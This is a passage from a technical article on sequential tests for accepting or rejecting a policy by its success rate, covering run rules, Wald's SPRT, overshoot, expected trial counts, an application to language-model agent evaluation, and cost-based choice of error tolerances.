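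The run rule does better in the last row of the table, taking 34 trials on average at p = 0.99, against 94 for the counting rule. It needs fewer trials whenever the success rate is above about 93%, because its target is only 29 rewards in a row and a very good policy often gets them in its first 29 trials. But those trials also give a count of 29 rewards to 0 punishments, so a counting rule could accept such a policy just as early if its reward target depended on the number of punishments so far.

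### Start-up tests for equipment

Engineers developed these run rules decades before anyone applied them to learned policies. A *start-up demonstration test* judges a generator, water pump or car battery by starting it repeatedly. In the version that Hahn and Gage studied in 1983, the buyer accepts the unit after a set number of successful starts in a row and ignores the failures. They derived a recursion for the distribution of the test's length. For x > 2m, the first run of m ends at attempt x if the last m attempts succeed, the one before them fails, and no run has ended earlier:

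P(N = x) = q p^m · P(N > x − m − 1).

A buyer can use this recursion to set a cap on attempts, so that the accept-only test can also reject. *Run related probability function and their application to start-up demonstration tests* (Bi, Oh and Cho, 2016) calculates the probabilities for a run of 25 consecutive successful starts. A unit that starts 99% of the time achieves this run within 55 attempts with probability 0.98, and one that starts 90% of the time does so with probability 0.28. Equipment of this kind often has to be very reliable, and run rules need the fewest attempts when reliability is high.

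In 1993 Viveros and Balakrishnan derived the average length of the accept-only test, showed how to draw conclusions about p from its results, and extended the test to correlated starts. In 2000 Balakrishnan and Chan added rejection at the d-th failure in *Start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units upon observing d failures*, and derived the exact distribution and mean of the number of trials. Vance and McDonald had already studied the underlying model in 1979 for sampling plans based on runs, according to *Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods* (Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, 2013).

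The same review describes a growing number of ways to combine acceptance and rejection criteria. In 2008 Smith and Griffith introduced three: total successes against total failures, a run of successes against a run of failures, and total successes against a run of failures. The first is the two-count rule, which clinical statisticians and Kuang and colleagues each arrived at separately. Other designs reject a unit when two failures come too close together.

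One rule from this family appears in work on language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a system that solves a problem in N steps, retrying each step until a check accepts it. The run ends at the N-th acceptance or after R rejections in a row. If each attempt has the same rejection probability q, a step succeeds with probability 1 − q^R, and all N steps succeed with probability (1 − q^R)^N. For q = 0.5, R = 5 and N = 10, this is 73%.

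This rule works well as a limit on retries, but it is impractical as an acceptance test. To meet the tolerances of the running example, it would have to reject after six punishments in a row and accept after 35,977 rewards in total. If it rejected after a shorter streak, no reward target would meet both tolerances. Testing a policy with p = 0.90 would take about 39,000 trials on average, or roughly nine months at ten minutes per trial.

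Designers choose among these rules by minimising the expected number of trials subject to limits on the two errors. Gera (2013), in *A Start-Up Demonstration Test Involving Distant Failures*, gives an example with loose limits, where the test must accept a unit with p = 0.9 at least 80% of the time and one with p = 0.7 at most 25% of the time. The best earlier design accepted after six successes in a row and rejected after two failures with at most three successes between them. Gera's design also accepts at eight successes and rejects at two failures in total. At p = 0.9, this reduces the average number of trials from 7.19 to 6.64 and the standard deviation from 2.64 to 1.47.

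Gera's main addition was total counts, but the run of six also helps. The closest rule based on totals alone accepts at seven successes and rejects at two failures. It takes 7.09 trials on average at p = 0.9 and accepts a unit with p = 0.7 slightly too often, 25.5% of the time. Gera's design saves a trial whenever a unit starts with six straight successes, which happens in 53% of tests at p = 0.9. As with 29 to 0, the benefit comes mainly from accepting a clean start early.

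### What a run throws away

When trials are independent, every sequence of r rewards and s punishments has probability p^r q^s, so only the counts carry information about p. *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* (2018) notes that this remains true when the number of trials is random.

A run rule can give different verdicts to sequences with the same counts, so irrelevant luck affects the result. With m = 29 and d = 63, a policy that gets 62 punishments and then 29 rewards passes, although it succeeded in only 32% of its trials. A policy that gets 28 rewards before every punishment fails, although it succeeded in 1,764 of 1,827 trials, or 97%. Both sequences are very improbable, but milder versions of the same mistake are common, and the rule needs extra trials to make up for them.

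The rule also makes poor use of its trials. In the average test of a policy with p = 0.90, about 165 of the 193 trials belong to failed attempts. The rule counts the punishment that ended each of these attempts but not the rewards before it, so a failed attempt with 28 rewards counts the same as one with none.

For a given number of trials, no rule that uses the order of the results can do better than the best rule that only counts rewards. The likelihood of the results under p = 0.90, divided by their likelihood under p = 0.80, grows by a factor of 9/8 with each reward and halves with each punishment, so after 109 trials this ratio depends only on the number of rewards. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepting when the ratio is high gives the lowest possible probability of wrong rejection for a given probability of wrong acceptance. This limit applies to every rule that uses at most 109 trials.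 The earlier rule of accepting after 20 rewards in a row within 109 trials does much worse than the limit, with both error probabilities at about 20%.

The argument also holds under a weaker assumption than independent trials with a fixed p. Balakrishnan and colleagues study units whose success probabilities vary at random from one unit to the next but stay fixed during each unit's test. The results are then *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of the same number of successes and failures is equally probable, so runs still carry no extra information about p. Order becomes informative only if the chance of success changes during the test or depends on recent results. Clustered failures might justify a run rule, but the formulas above would no longer give that rule's error probabilities.

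### Giving up when punishments catch up

The unwritten rule of giving up once punishments equal or outnumber rewards can also reject early, but it has no target for acceptance. The policy passes if rewards stay ahead of punishments through the end of the planned trials. Kuang and Leung use the term *premature termination error* for the rejection of a policy that would have finished ahead.

If x punishments and kx rewards come in random order, the probability that their counts tie at some point is 2/(k + 1). Half of this probability comes from sequences that start with a punishment and half from sequences that start with a reward, because swapping rewards and punishments up to the first tie turns each kind into the other, as in the reflection argument given earlier.

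That calculation fixes the final counts in advance, whereas a tester normally knows only that the trials are independent. The matching result for independent trials comes from a short equation. Let t be the probability that a policy with a lead of one ever loses it. The next trial is a punishment with probability q, and the lead is gone. Otherwise the lead grows to two, and the policy must lose it one step at a time, each with probability t. So

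t = q + pt²,

which has the solutions 1 and q/p. If p is above one half, the lead tends to grow and the policy may never lose it, so the smaller solution, q/p, is the right one. The first trial is a punishment with probability q and a reward with probability p. The chance of giving up at some point is therefore

q + p·(q/p) = 2q.

This agrees with the earlier formula, because a policy with k rewards for every punishment has q = 1/(k + 1). If p is one half or less, the tester is certain to give up eventually.

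Over a long test, the acceptance curve is therefore 2p − 1 for p above one half. In the running example, the rule rejects the better policy 20% of the time and accepts the worse one 60% of the time. Running more trials hardly changes either figure, because most rejections happen in the first two trials. With p = 0.90, the rule rejects the policy after the first trial 10% of the time and after the second 9% of the time. All later trials together add 1%. The better policy would need a success rate of at least 97.5% for the rule to wrongly reject it no more than 5% of the time.

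Kuang and Leung suggest forgiving a punishment on the first trial. If the second trial is also a punishment, the tester stops. Otherwise the test goes on under the original rule. To find the new error, they drop the first punishment and apply the reflection argument to what is left, which gives

2(x − 1)/(kx + x − 1).

This formula holds only if the first trial is a punishment. If the first trial is a reward, there is no initial punishment to forgive, and the policy can still fall back to a tie. For example, with two rewards and one punishment (x = 1, k = 2), the formula gives an error of zero. But the three possible orders are punishment–reward–reward, reward–punishment–reward and reward–reward–punishment. The second reaches a tie after two trials, so the true error is one third.

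Sequences that start with a reward and later tie make up 1/(k + 1) of the total, as before. Those that start with a punishment make up another 1/(k + 1), and the formula gives their chance of failing. The full error is therefore

[1/(k + 1)]·[1 + 2(x − 1)/(kx + x − 1)].

With 90 rewards and 10 punishments, the corrected error is 11.8%, while the published formula gives 18.2%. The error under the original rule is 20%, so forgiving the first punishment helps much more than the paper claims. The paper's simulation also gave 18.2%, so it probably also removed a punishment from every sequence before it began. For independent trials, the corrected error is q + 2q², or 12% at p = 0.90.

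A more forgiving rule makes wrong rejection even less likely but wrong acceptance more likely. If the tester gives up only when punishments lead by two, the same reasoning as for t gives a rejection probability of (q/p)², which is 1.2% for a policy with p = 0.90 and 6.3% for one with p = 0.80. The worse policy now passes 94% of the time. Both policies earn rewards much faster than punishments, so rewards will outnumber punishments for both under any rule that weights them equally. A rule that separates 90% from 80% has to count a punishment several times as much as a reward.

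## The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) uses the likelihood ratio of p1 to p0. The tester updates the ratio after every trial, accepts the policy once the ratio is high enough, and rejects it once the ratio is low enough. In the running example, each reward multiplies the ratio by 9/8 and each punishment halves it, so it takes 5.9 rewards to offset one punishment.

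### Scoring each trial

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. After r rewards and s punishments, the log likelihood ratio, or score, is

Λ = r·ln(p1/p0) + s·ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

In the running example, each reward adds 0.118 and each punishment subtracts 0.693. The score starts at zero, and after each trial the tester applies this rule:

- Accept the policy if Λ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α), which is ln 9.5 = 2.251.
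- Reject the policy if Λ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α)), which is ln(1/18) = −2.890.
- Otherwise, run another trial.

Twenty straight rewards bring the score to 2.356, so a policy with a clean start passes after 20 trials. Five straight punishments bring it to −3.466, so the quickest rejection takes five. Here is a mixed sequence, trial by trial:

| Trial | Result | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward | 0.118 | Continue |
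| 2 | Reward | 0.236 | Continue |
| 3 | Punishment | −0.458 | Continue |
| 4 | Reward | −0.340 | Continue |
| 5 | Punishment | −1.033 | Continue |
| 6 | Punishment | −1.726 | Continue |
| 7 | Reward | −1.608 | Continue |
| 8 | Punishment | −2.301 | Continue |
| 9 | Punishment | −2.995 | Reject |

The tester can calculate the limits in advance and then only has to count rewards and punishments. The policy passes when its number of rewards reaches the value in the second column of the next table. It fails if, when it receives a punishment, its number of rewards is at or below the value in the third column.

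| Punishments so far | Accept at this many rewards | Reject with this many rewards or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 25 | – |
| 2 | 31 | – |
| 3 | 37 | – |
| 4 | 43 | – |
| 5 | 49 | 4 |
| 6 | 55 | 10 |
| 7 | 61 | 16 |
| 8 | 67 | 22 |

The two-count rule required 93 rewards from every policy. In the sequential test, the number of rewards needed to pass starts at 20 and rises by five or six with each punishment, so a very good policy can pass early. On a graph of rewards against punishments, the limits for accepting and rejecting are parallel lines, and the test continues while the results stay between them.

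### Why the thresholds roughly control the errors

Let B be the likelihood ratio at which the tester accepts, and A the ratio at which the tester rejects. Every sequence that ends in acceptance is at least B times as probable under p1 as under p0. Adding up all these sequences gives the probability of acceptance at each rate, which is 1 − β under p1 and α under p0. Therefore

1 − β ≥ Bα, and by the same argument for rejection, β ≤ A(1 − α).

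*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves both inequalities. If the ratio always equalled one of the thresholds when the test stopped, they would be equalities, and solving them would give Wald's choices, B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). The notes describe a case where this happens, in which each observation multiplies or divides the ratio by the same factor and both thresholds are whole-number powers of that factor.

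In the running example the steps are unequal, so the score usually jumps past the threshold. Statisticians call the excess *overshoot*. A policy with 25 rewards and one punishment has a score of 2.2514, which exceeds the acceptance threshold by about 0.0001. One with 20 rewards and no punishments exceeds it by 0.104. Overshoot at rejection can be much larger, because the last step is always a punishment, which can carry the score up to 0.693 past the threshold.

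Overshoot means that the tester stops with more evidence than the threshold required. This tends to make the errors smaller than planned, but it does not guarantee that both stay within their targets. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives the bounds that Wald's thresholds do guarantee. The probability of wrong acceptance is at most α/(1 − β), the probability of wrong rejection is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. For the running example, these bounds are 10.5%, 5.6% and 15%. At most one of the errors can therefore exceed its target, and only slightly.

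The step sizes further narrow the range of possible error rates. A reward multiplies the ratio by at most 9/8 and a punishment divides it by at most 2, so the wrong acceptance rate must lie between 8.9% and 10.3%, and the wrong rejection rate between 2.5% and 5.1%. Estimating the average overshoot at each threshold gives actual rates of about 9.7% and 3.9%. Both are within the tester's limits, with some room to spare for wrong rejection.

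Overshoot matters more when failures are rare and each one moves the score a long way. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* (Causey, 1985) examines a test of a 1% failure rate against a 7% one, with a 5% target for both error probabilities. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the 7% rate by seven. The actual probability of wrongly rejecting the 1% rate was only 2.8%, while the probability of wrongly accepting it was 4.9%.

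Causey's method works through the test one trial at a time. For each possible count of failures, a computer stores the probability that the test has reached that count without stopping. It splits this probability between success and failure on the next trial, and adds any part that crosses a threshold to the total for that verdict. Causey then adjusted the thresholds and repeated the calculation until both error rates were close to 5%. The final design used nominal error rates of 10.5% and 4.8% to get actual rates of 5.0% each. This calculation takes a modern computer a fraction of a second, so a tester with success-or-failure results has little reason to rely on the approximation.

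A tester who wants to guarantee both error limits without any calculation can accept at a ratio of 1/α and reject at a ratio of β. In the running example, this moves the thresholds for the log of the ratio to 2.303 and −2.996 and adds two or three trials to the average test. Fischer and Ramdas also propose a method that enlarges each step of the ratio by as much as the error limits allow and cuts off any excess at the threshold. It keeps both guarantees and never stops later than the test with these thresholds. In their simulations with normally distributed data, it needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test.

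### The expected number of trials

The average length of the test follows from *Wald's equation*. Let D be the average change in the score per trial towards the true hypothesis, which is the *information per trial*. Then

E[N] = (average distance the score travels towards the true hypothesis) / D.

Engineering LibreTexts' *Random Stopping Trials* derives the average final score by adding up each trial's average contribution. Trial n contributes only if the test has not already stopped, which depends on the first n − 1 results. Since trial n is independent of those results, its average contribution is D times the probability that the test reaches it. Summing these probabilities over all n gives E[N], so the average final score is D·E[N].

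This argument requires E[N] to be finite. Engineering LibreTexts shows how it can fail otherwise, using a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses and stops when one unit ahead. The gambler is certain to stop eventually with a gain of one, although the average gain per toss is zero. Wald's equation would give 1 = 0, but it doesn't apply because the average number of tosses is infinite. For the SPRT, E[N] is finite because the probability that the test lasts more than n trials shrinks at least exponentially as n grows, as the MIT notes prove.

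For a policy with p = 0.90, the information per trial is

0.9 × 0.1178 − 0.1 × 0.6931 = 0.0367.

Ignoring overshoot, the score ends at 2.251 with probability 0.95 and at −2.890 with probability 0.05, so its average final value is 1.994. Dividing by 0.0367 gives 54.4 trials.

For a policy with p = 0.80, the score moves towards rejection by an average of

0.2 × 0.6931 − 0.8 × 0.1178 = 0.0444

per trial. Its average final value is 0.10 × 2.251 − 0.90 × 2.890 = −2.376, so the expected number of trials is 53.5.

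The test therefore takes an estimated 54 trials on average at either rate. The true averages are slightly higher, about 57 trials for the better policy and 59 for the worse one, because the score ends slightly past the threshold. This is roughly half the 109 trials that the fixed-size test needs, so at ten minutes a trial, the average test takes under ten hours instead of 18. The two-count rule takes 103 trials for the better policy and 84 for the worse one.

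Savings of this size are typical. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) compared the SPRT with a fixed-size test that has the same error probabilities, replacing the score with one that moves continuously and so cannot overshoot. When the two error probabilities are equal, the average saving is between 36% and 75%. It is 46% when both are 10%, 51% when both are 5% and 58% when both are 1%. The saving approaches 75% very slowly as the errors shrink, reaching 70% only when both probabilities are about two in ten million.

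The test can save fewer trials when its two error rates are unequal. Doerks and colleagues measure the saving under whichever hypothesis takes longer to test, and find that it can come arbitrarily close to zero when both error rates are very small but unequal. In the running example, where the error rates are modest, the saving relative to 109 trials is still 46% for the worse policy and 48% for the better one.

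### Other success rates

A real policy will rarely have a success rate of exactly 80% or 90%. The acceptance curve comes from treating the likelihood ratio as the stake in a fair game. If p = 0.80, the average factor by which a trial changes the ratio is 0.8 × 9/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1 throughout the test. At other success rates this is no longer true, but raising the ratio to a suitable power h makes the game fair again. The power must satisfy

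p(9/8)^h + (1 − p)(1/2)^h = 1.

The average of the ratio to the power h is then still 1 when the test stops. Ignoring overshoot, the ratio is 9.5 if the tester accepts and 1/18 if the tester rejects. If L is the probability of acceptance, then L × 9.5^h + (1 − L) × 18^(−h) = 1. Solving the two equations gives both p and L in terms of h:

p = (1 − 2^(−h)) / ((9/8)^h − 2^(−h)),

L = (1 − 18^(−h)) / (9.5^h − 18^(−h)).

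There is usually no simple formula for L in terms of p. Instead, the tester picks values of h and plots the resulting pairs. Putting each L into Wald's equation also gives the expected number of trials:

| h | p | Accepts | E[N], ignoring overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.738 | 1.1% | 30 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 10% | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 27% | 71 |
| 0 | 0.855 | 56% | 80 |
| −0.5 | 0.879 | 83% | 70 |
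| −1 | 0.900 | 95% | 54 |
| −2 | 0.935 | 99.7% | 35 |

The row for h = 0 needs separate treatment, because both formulas become 0/0. As h approaches zero, p approaches 0.693/(0.693 + 0.118) = 0.855 and L approaches 2.890/(2.890 + 2.251) = 0.562. At this success rate, rewards and punishments balance and the score has no tendency to move either way. Wald's equation then gives no answer, since D is zero. But the average squared score still grows in proportion to the number of trials, by 0.118 × 0.693 = 0.0816 per trial. When the test stops, its average is 2.251 × 2.890 = 6.507, so

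E[N] = 6.507/0.0816 ≈ 80.

This is the peak. With overshoot it is just under 90, which is still shorter than the fixed-size test.

The test gets much shorter as the policy's success rate p moves outside the gap between p0 and p1. A policy that succeeds half the time takes about 11 trials to reject, compared with 34 under the two-count rule. A policy with p = 0.95 takes about 30 trials to accept, compared with 98 under the two-count rule and 69 under the rule that accepts after 29 rewards in a row. The main advantage of run rules was that they accept a policy early if it starts with an unbroken run of successes. The SPRT does this too, without discarding any counts.

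Distinguishing between higher success rates takes far more trials. University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* tabulates tests with the same error limits as the running example. The test to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes an average of 639 trials if the true rate is 1% and 607 if it is 2%. The average peaks at 925 trials when the true rate is about 1.4%, and even a policy that never fails needs 222 trials.

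### What the optimality theorem promises

The SPRT has a claim to efficiency that none of the counting rules can match. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved the following theorem for independent, identically distributed trials:

**Take an SPRT with A < 1 < B, and let α and β be its actual error probabilities. If any other test has a wrong acceptance probability of at most α and a wrong rejection probability of at most β, then its expected number of trials is at least as large as the SPRT's, both at p0 and at p1.**

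The MIT notes call this theorem "unexpectedly strong". It means that a designer cannot shorten the test for good policies even by allowing a longer test for bad ones. It covers every possible stopping rule, including ones that use the order of the results.

The theorem refers to a test's actual errors, which are about 9.7% and 3.9% in the running example. No rule with errors at or below those levels can be shorter on average at either rate. A rule that used the full 10% and 5% allowed could be shorter. The tester could get one by moving the SPRT's rejection threshold closer to zero, as Causey's adjustment does.

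The theorem also doesn't cover success rates between p0 and p1. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the expected number of trials at those rates can exceed that of the fixed-size test. This happens in the running example if the tester lowers the error rates from 10% and 5% to 0.1% each. The SPRT's average then peaks at about 584 trials, while the normal approximation gives about 468 for a fixed-size test. The peak grows with the square of the distance to the thresholds, because a score with no drift reaches them only through random variation.

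A single test can also run much longer than the average. Suppose a policy repeatedly produces six rewards followed by one punishment. Each cycle of seven trials raises the score by only 0.014, so the test would accept the policy at trial 804. If some cycles had five rewards instead of six, the score could stay between the thresholds forever. This has probability zero, but no fixed number of trials is certain to end the test, so a tester with a limited budget must cap the number of trials, which changes the error probabilities.

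Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest peak in expected length, given the same limits on the errors. Gary Lorden's answer, the *2-SPRT*, uses a third success rate between p0 and p1, such as 0.855. It runs two one-sided tests on the same trials, comparing this middle rate with p0 in one and with p1 in the other. The first test accepts the policy once the results count strongly enough against p0, and the second rejects it once they count strongly enough against p1. The tester follows whichever test stops first.

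On a graph of the counts, the limits of the 2-SPRT converge, so the test has a maximum length. In Causey's comparison of 1% and 7% failure rates, with both tests adjusted to errors of about 5%, the 2-SPRT needed an average of 67.1 trials at a failure rate of 3%, against 72.2 for the SPRT. At 1%, it needed 66.8 against 62.5. Huffman (1980) compared the 2-SPRT with computed optimal tests for the mean of an exponential distribution and found that its largest average sample size was within about 1% of the smallest possible. The 2-SPRT is a sensible choice when the tester expects many policies to have failure rates between the two being compared. If most policies are clearly good or clearly bad, the ordinary SPRT needs fewer trials on average.

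### An application to language-model agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, often with software tools. In each trial, the agent runs once on a test scenario, and an evaluator marks the output as acceptable or not. The aim is to find out whether a change to the agent's instructions, tools or model has made it worse, without paying for more runs than necessary.

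AgentAssay reverses the running example's α and β. Its α is the probability of failing an agent that meets the standard, and its β is the probability of passing one that does not. It also puts the worse success rate in the numerator of the likelihood ratio, so rewards lower the score and a low score means a pass. Neither choice affects the verdicts, but a reader who copies the thresholds without noticing would swap the two error limits.

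The paper's worked example has a required success rate of 90%, a drop of 10 percentage points to detect, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. After swapping the letters, this is exactly the running example. The paper gives 52 expected trials at p = 0.90, 34 at p = 0.80, and 109 for a fixed-size test. These figures do not follow from its own formulas:

| Quantity | Printed in the example | From the paper's formula |
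|---|---|---|
| Expected trials at p = 0.90 | 52 | 54.4, after correcting a sign |
| Expected trials at p = 0.80 | 34 | 53.5 |
| Fixed number of trials | 109 | 190 |

The formula for p = 0.90 gives −54.4 as printed because its numerator and denominator use opposite signs for the score. The error at p = 0.80 matters more because it turns a saving of about half into one of 69%. The fixed-size formula gives too large a sample size for testing one agent against a fixed standard, because it includes a factor of two meant for comparing two samples that each vary randomly. The printed 109 happens to be the correct exact size for this one-sample test, so the true saving is close to 50% at both success rates, or slightly less with overshoot.

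Bhardwaj also measured the savings on agents for online shopping, customer support and writing code, using four language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4-Maverick. For ten combinations of model and task, Bhardwaj repeated each testing method 25 times. The fixed-size method always used 100 trials and cost an average of $0.287 per check. The SPRT used 22 trials and cost $0.064, a saving of 78%.

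Every agent in this experiment had a pass rate of 100%, so the SPRT received only rewards and stopped at the same point each time. This is why the paper reports a spread of zero around the 22 trials, which is the fewest the test needs to accept an agent. The thresholds would require 22 passes in a row if the better rate were close to 100% and the worse one ten points lower. In the running example, a perfect policy passes after 20 trials instead of 109, or 82% fewer. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

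The experiment also could not show how well the SPRT detects a decline, because no pass rate declined. The paper reports a detection power of zero for both the fixed-size test and the SPRT, but it measures power as sensitivity to changes in behaviour, such as response length or the pattern of steps, which pass-or-fail results do not record. A separate method based on those features had a power of 0.86. Checking the SPRT's error rates would require agents with known success rates near the two hypotheses, including some that should fail.

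AgentAssay's proposal for a *warm start* carries a greater risk. To save trials, the tester starts with a score calculated from earlier results instead of zero. The paper warns that if those results came from a different version of the agent, an error probability can grow by a factor of up to e^|Λ₀|, where Λ₀ is the starting score. It adds that the effect stays small with up to 20 earlier trials. But in its worked example, 20 successes in 20 earlier trials give a starting score of 2.356 in favour of acceptance, which is past the threshold of 2.251, so the new version would pass without any trials of its own.

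## Setting error tolerances and a budget

The running example allows a 10% chance of wrong acceptance and a 5% chance of wrong rejection. These are conventional figures, chosen without considering the robot or its users. A tester who knows roughly how much a trial and a wrong verdict would cost can calculate better ones.

### What a smaller error costs

Suppose the tester tolerates a wrong acceptance probability of ε. The SPRT then accepts at a likelihood ratio of about 1/ε, so its score must climb to ln(1/ε). With a good policy it climbs by D per trial on average, which gives

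E[N] ≈ ln(1/ε)/D.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that ln(1/ε)/D is also a lower bound on the average length, for a good policy, of any test that is certain to accept a good policy eventually and accepts a bad one with probability at most ε. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the SPRT's average length to this bound approaches one.

Halving ε adds ln 2/D trials, whatever ε was before. With D = 0.037 that is about 19 trials. Going from 10% to 5% costs the same as going from 0.02% to 0.01%. Narrowing the gap between p0 and p1 is much more expensive, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the gap:

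| Tolerated wrong acceptance | Trials, 80% against 90% | Trials, 85% against 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 211 |
| 1% | 126 | 423 |
| 0.1% | 188 | 634 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 845 |

For normally distributed scores, halving the gap multiplies the test length by exactly four. Here the factor is 3.4, because the comparison moves towards higher success rates, where results vary less. Narrowing the gap from both sides, to 82.5% against 87.5%, gives a factor of 3.9. Either way, a tester with trials to spare gains far more by tightening the error tolerance than by narrowing the gap.

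A tester who doesn't choose p1, and asks only whether the policy is better than 80%, can't put an upper limit on the average number of trials. Agrawal and colleagues show that as the true rate approaches the standard, tests of this kind need an average number of trials of order (1/D)·ln ln(1/D), even with ε held fixed. Most of that growth comes from 1/D, which has no upper limit when the policy may be arbitrarily close to the standard, since the ln ln(1/D) factor grows very slowly.

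A stricter limit on wrong acceptance mostly lengthens the tests of good policies, adding about 19 trials (ln 2/0.037) each time the limit is halved. A stricter limit on wrong rejection mostly lengthens the tests of bad policies, adding about 16 trials (ln 2/0.044) per halving.

At loose tolerances the formula is only a rough guide. In the running example it gives 63 trials for the better policy, but the SPRT takes about 57, because a test that may reject 5% of good policies can stop sooner than one that must accept them all. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) splits such discrepancies into separate terms. For Wald's test, the largest term usually came from using the nominal error limits instead of the test's actual error rates. The running example fits this pattern, since Wald's equation gives 54.4 trials with the nominal limits of 10%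 and 5%, and 56.7 with the actual rates of 9.7% and 3.9%.

### The tolerance that minimises total cost

Let c be the price of a trial and L the loss from accepting a bad policy. A simple estimate of the total cost is

c·ln(1/ε)/D + L·ε.

Its derivative with respect to ε is −c/(Dε) + L, which is zero at

**ε\* = c/(L·D).**

If a trial costs $10, a wrong acceptance costs $1,000,000 and D is 0.037, then ε\* is 0.00027, or about one in 3,700. The test takes about 220 trials on average:

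| Tolerated error | Trials | Trial cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | $810 | $50,000 | $50,810 |
| 1% | 124 | $1,245 | $10,000 | $11,245 |
| 0.027% (ε\*) | 222 | $2,221 | $270 | $2,491 |
| 0.0027% | 284 | $2,843 | $27 | $2,870 |

The usual 5% tolerance costs about twenty times as much as the best one. Setting the tolerance ten times too loose adds about $1,800, compared with about $380 for setting it ten times too strict. A tester who is unsure of L is therefore better off overestimating it.

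At the optimum, the expected loss is always c/D, which here is $270, the price of 27 trials. If L is less than c/D, ε\* exceeds 1 and the formula no longer applies. Testing is then probably not worth its price because so little is at stake.

The estimate omits overshoot, the cost of wrongly rejecting a good policy, and policies whose success rates lie between p0 and p1, which take longest to test. It is also inconsistent, because it counts the trials for a good policy but the loss for a bad one. Correcting this requires a prior probability that the policy is bad. If one policy in ten is bad, the trial cost gets a weight of 0.9 and the loss a weight of 0.1, and the best tolerance becomes nine times larger, 0.24%. The average test of a good policy then falls to about 163 trials.

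### Buying one trial at a time

In the Bayesian approach, the tester starts with a prior probability that the policy is bad, updates it after each trial, and then compares the cost of stopping now with the cost of continuing. In the general form given in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, the cost of stopping after n trials is the smallest expected loss available at that point plus nc, where c is the cost per trial.

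Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterised the best procedure under very general assumptions, with explicit solutions for two actions and a constant price per trial. Write b for the current probability that the policy is bad, and suppose for simplicity that both kinds of wrong verdict cost L. The lowest achievable expected cost from here on, V(b), satisfies

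V(b) = min{ bL, (1 − b)L, c + E[V(b′)] },

where b′ is the probability after one more trial. The three terms are the costs of accepting, rejecting and continuing. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use the same equation for problems with many hypotheses and several kinds of measurement. With two hypotheses and one kind of trial, its solution is an SPRT whose thresholds depend on c, L and the prior.

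The benefit of another trial must include the value of the trials that might follow it. Suppose b starts at 50%, with L = $1,000,000 and c = $10. The first trial cuts the expected loss from $500,000 to $450,000, so it is worth buying. After six straight rewards, b is 33%. A punishment on the seventh trial would double the odds that the policy is bad, but they would still be slightly below even. The tester would accept after either result, so the seventh trial has no value on its own. A tester who looked only one trial ahead would therefore stop and accept with an expected loss of $330,000, although a few hundred dollars' worth of trials would remove most of that loss.

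Cheng and Huan (2025) call such rules myopic in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*. They prove that the best rule stops exactly when the value of stopping is at least the expected value of continuing and making every later decision optimally. If the number of trials is capped, the tester can calculate these values backwards from the last trial. After that trial, the tester can only accept or reject, so V is the smaller of bL and (1 − b)L. One trial earlier, the tester averages V over the two possible results, adds c, and compares the sum with the value of stopping. Repeating this back to the start gives the right decision for every possible count.

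The answer is close to ε\*. At acceptance, the odds that the policy is bad equal the prior odds multiplied by the tolerated error. With even prior odds and ε = 0.00027, this gives 0.00027. When one policy in ten is bad, the prior odds are 1/9 and the tolerated error is 0.0024, which again gives 0.00027. So the tester should accept when the probability that the policy is bad falls to about c/(L·D), whatever the prior. Starting from even odds, a policy with no punishments reaches this threshold after 70 rewards, not six.

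Naghshvar and Javidi analyse an even simpler rule. They measure the loss from a wrong verdict in trials, here 100,000, and stop once the probability of a wrong verdict falls to one in 100,000. At that point, even a trial that removed all doubt would save no more than it costs. For two hypotheses, they prove that this rule's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fixed amount, however large the loss. The excess is still noticeable here, since the rule takes about 311 trials and costs about $630 more than stopping at ε\*.

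An earlier paper, *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012), gives 1/(L ln L) as the error limit that is asymptotically equivalent to a loss of L. In this example, that limit is below one in a million and leads to about 380 trials. All these tolerances produce the same leading term, ln L/D, so asymptotic results give little basis for choosing between them at realistic stakes.

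In a Bayesian analysis, the best final decision does not depend on the stopping rule, because the rule only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that is the same for every success rate (Parmigiani, 2012, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*). If the robot breaks after 60 trials, for instance, the tester can still calculate b from the counts and choose the verdict with the lower expected cost. However, the stopping rule does affect how often testers wrongly accept or reject policies in the long run.

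### Choosing without a prior

A tester with no credible prior could minimise the worst-case regret, as Adusumilli (2025) does in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*. Regret is the shortfall compared with someone who already knew the right choice and ran no trials, so it includes both the value lost through a wrong choice and the cost of the trials. Adusumilli points out that minimising the worst-case loss instead leads to never experimenting and always keeping the status quo.

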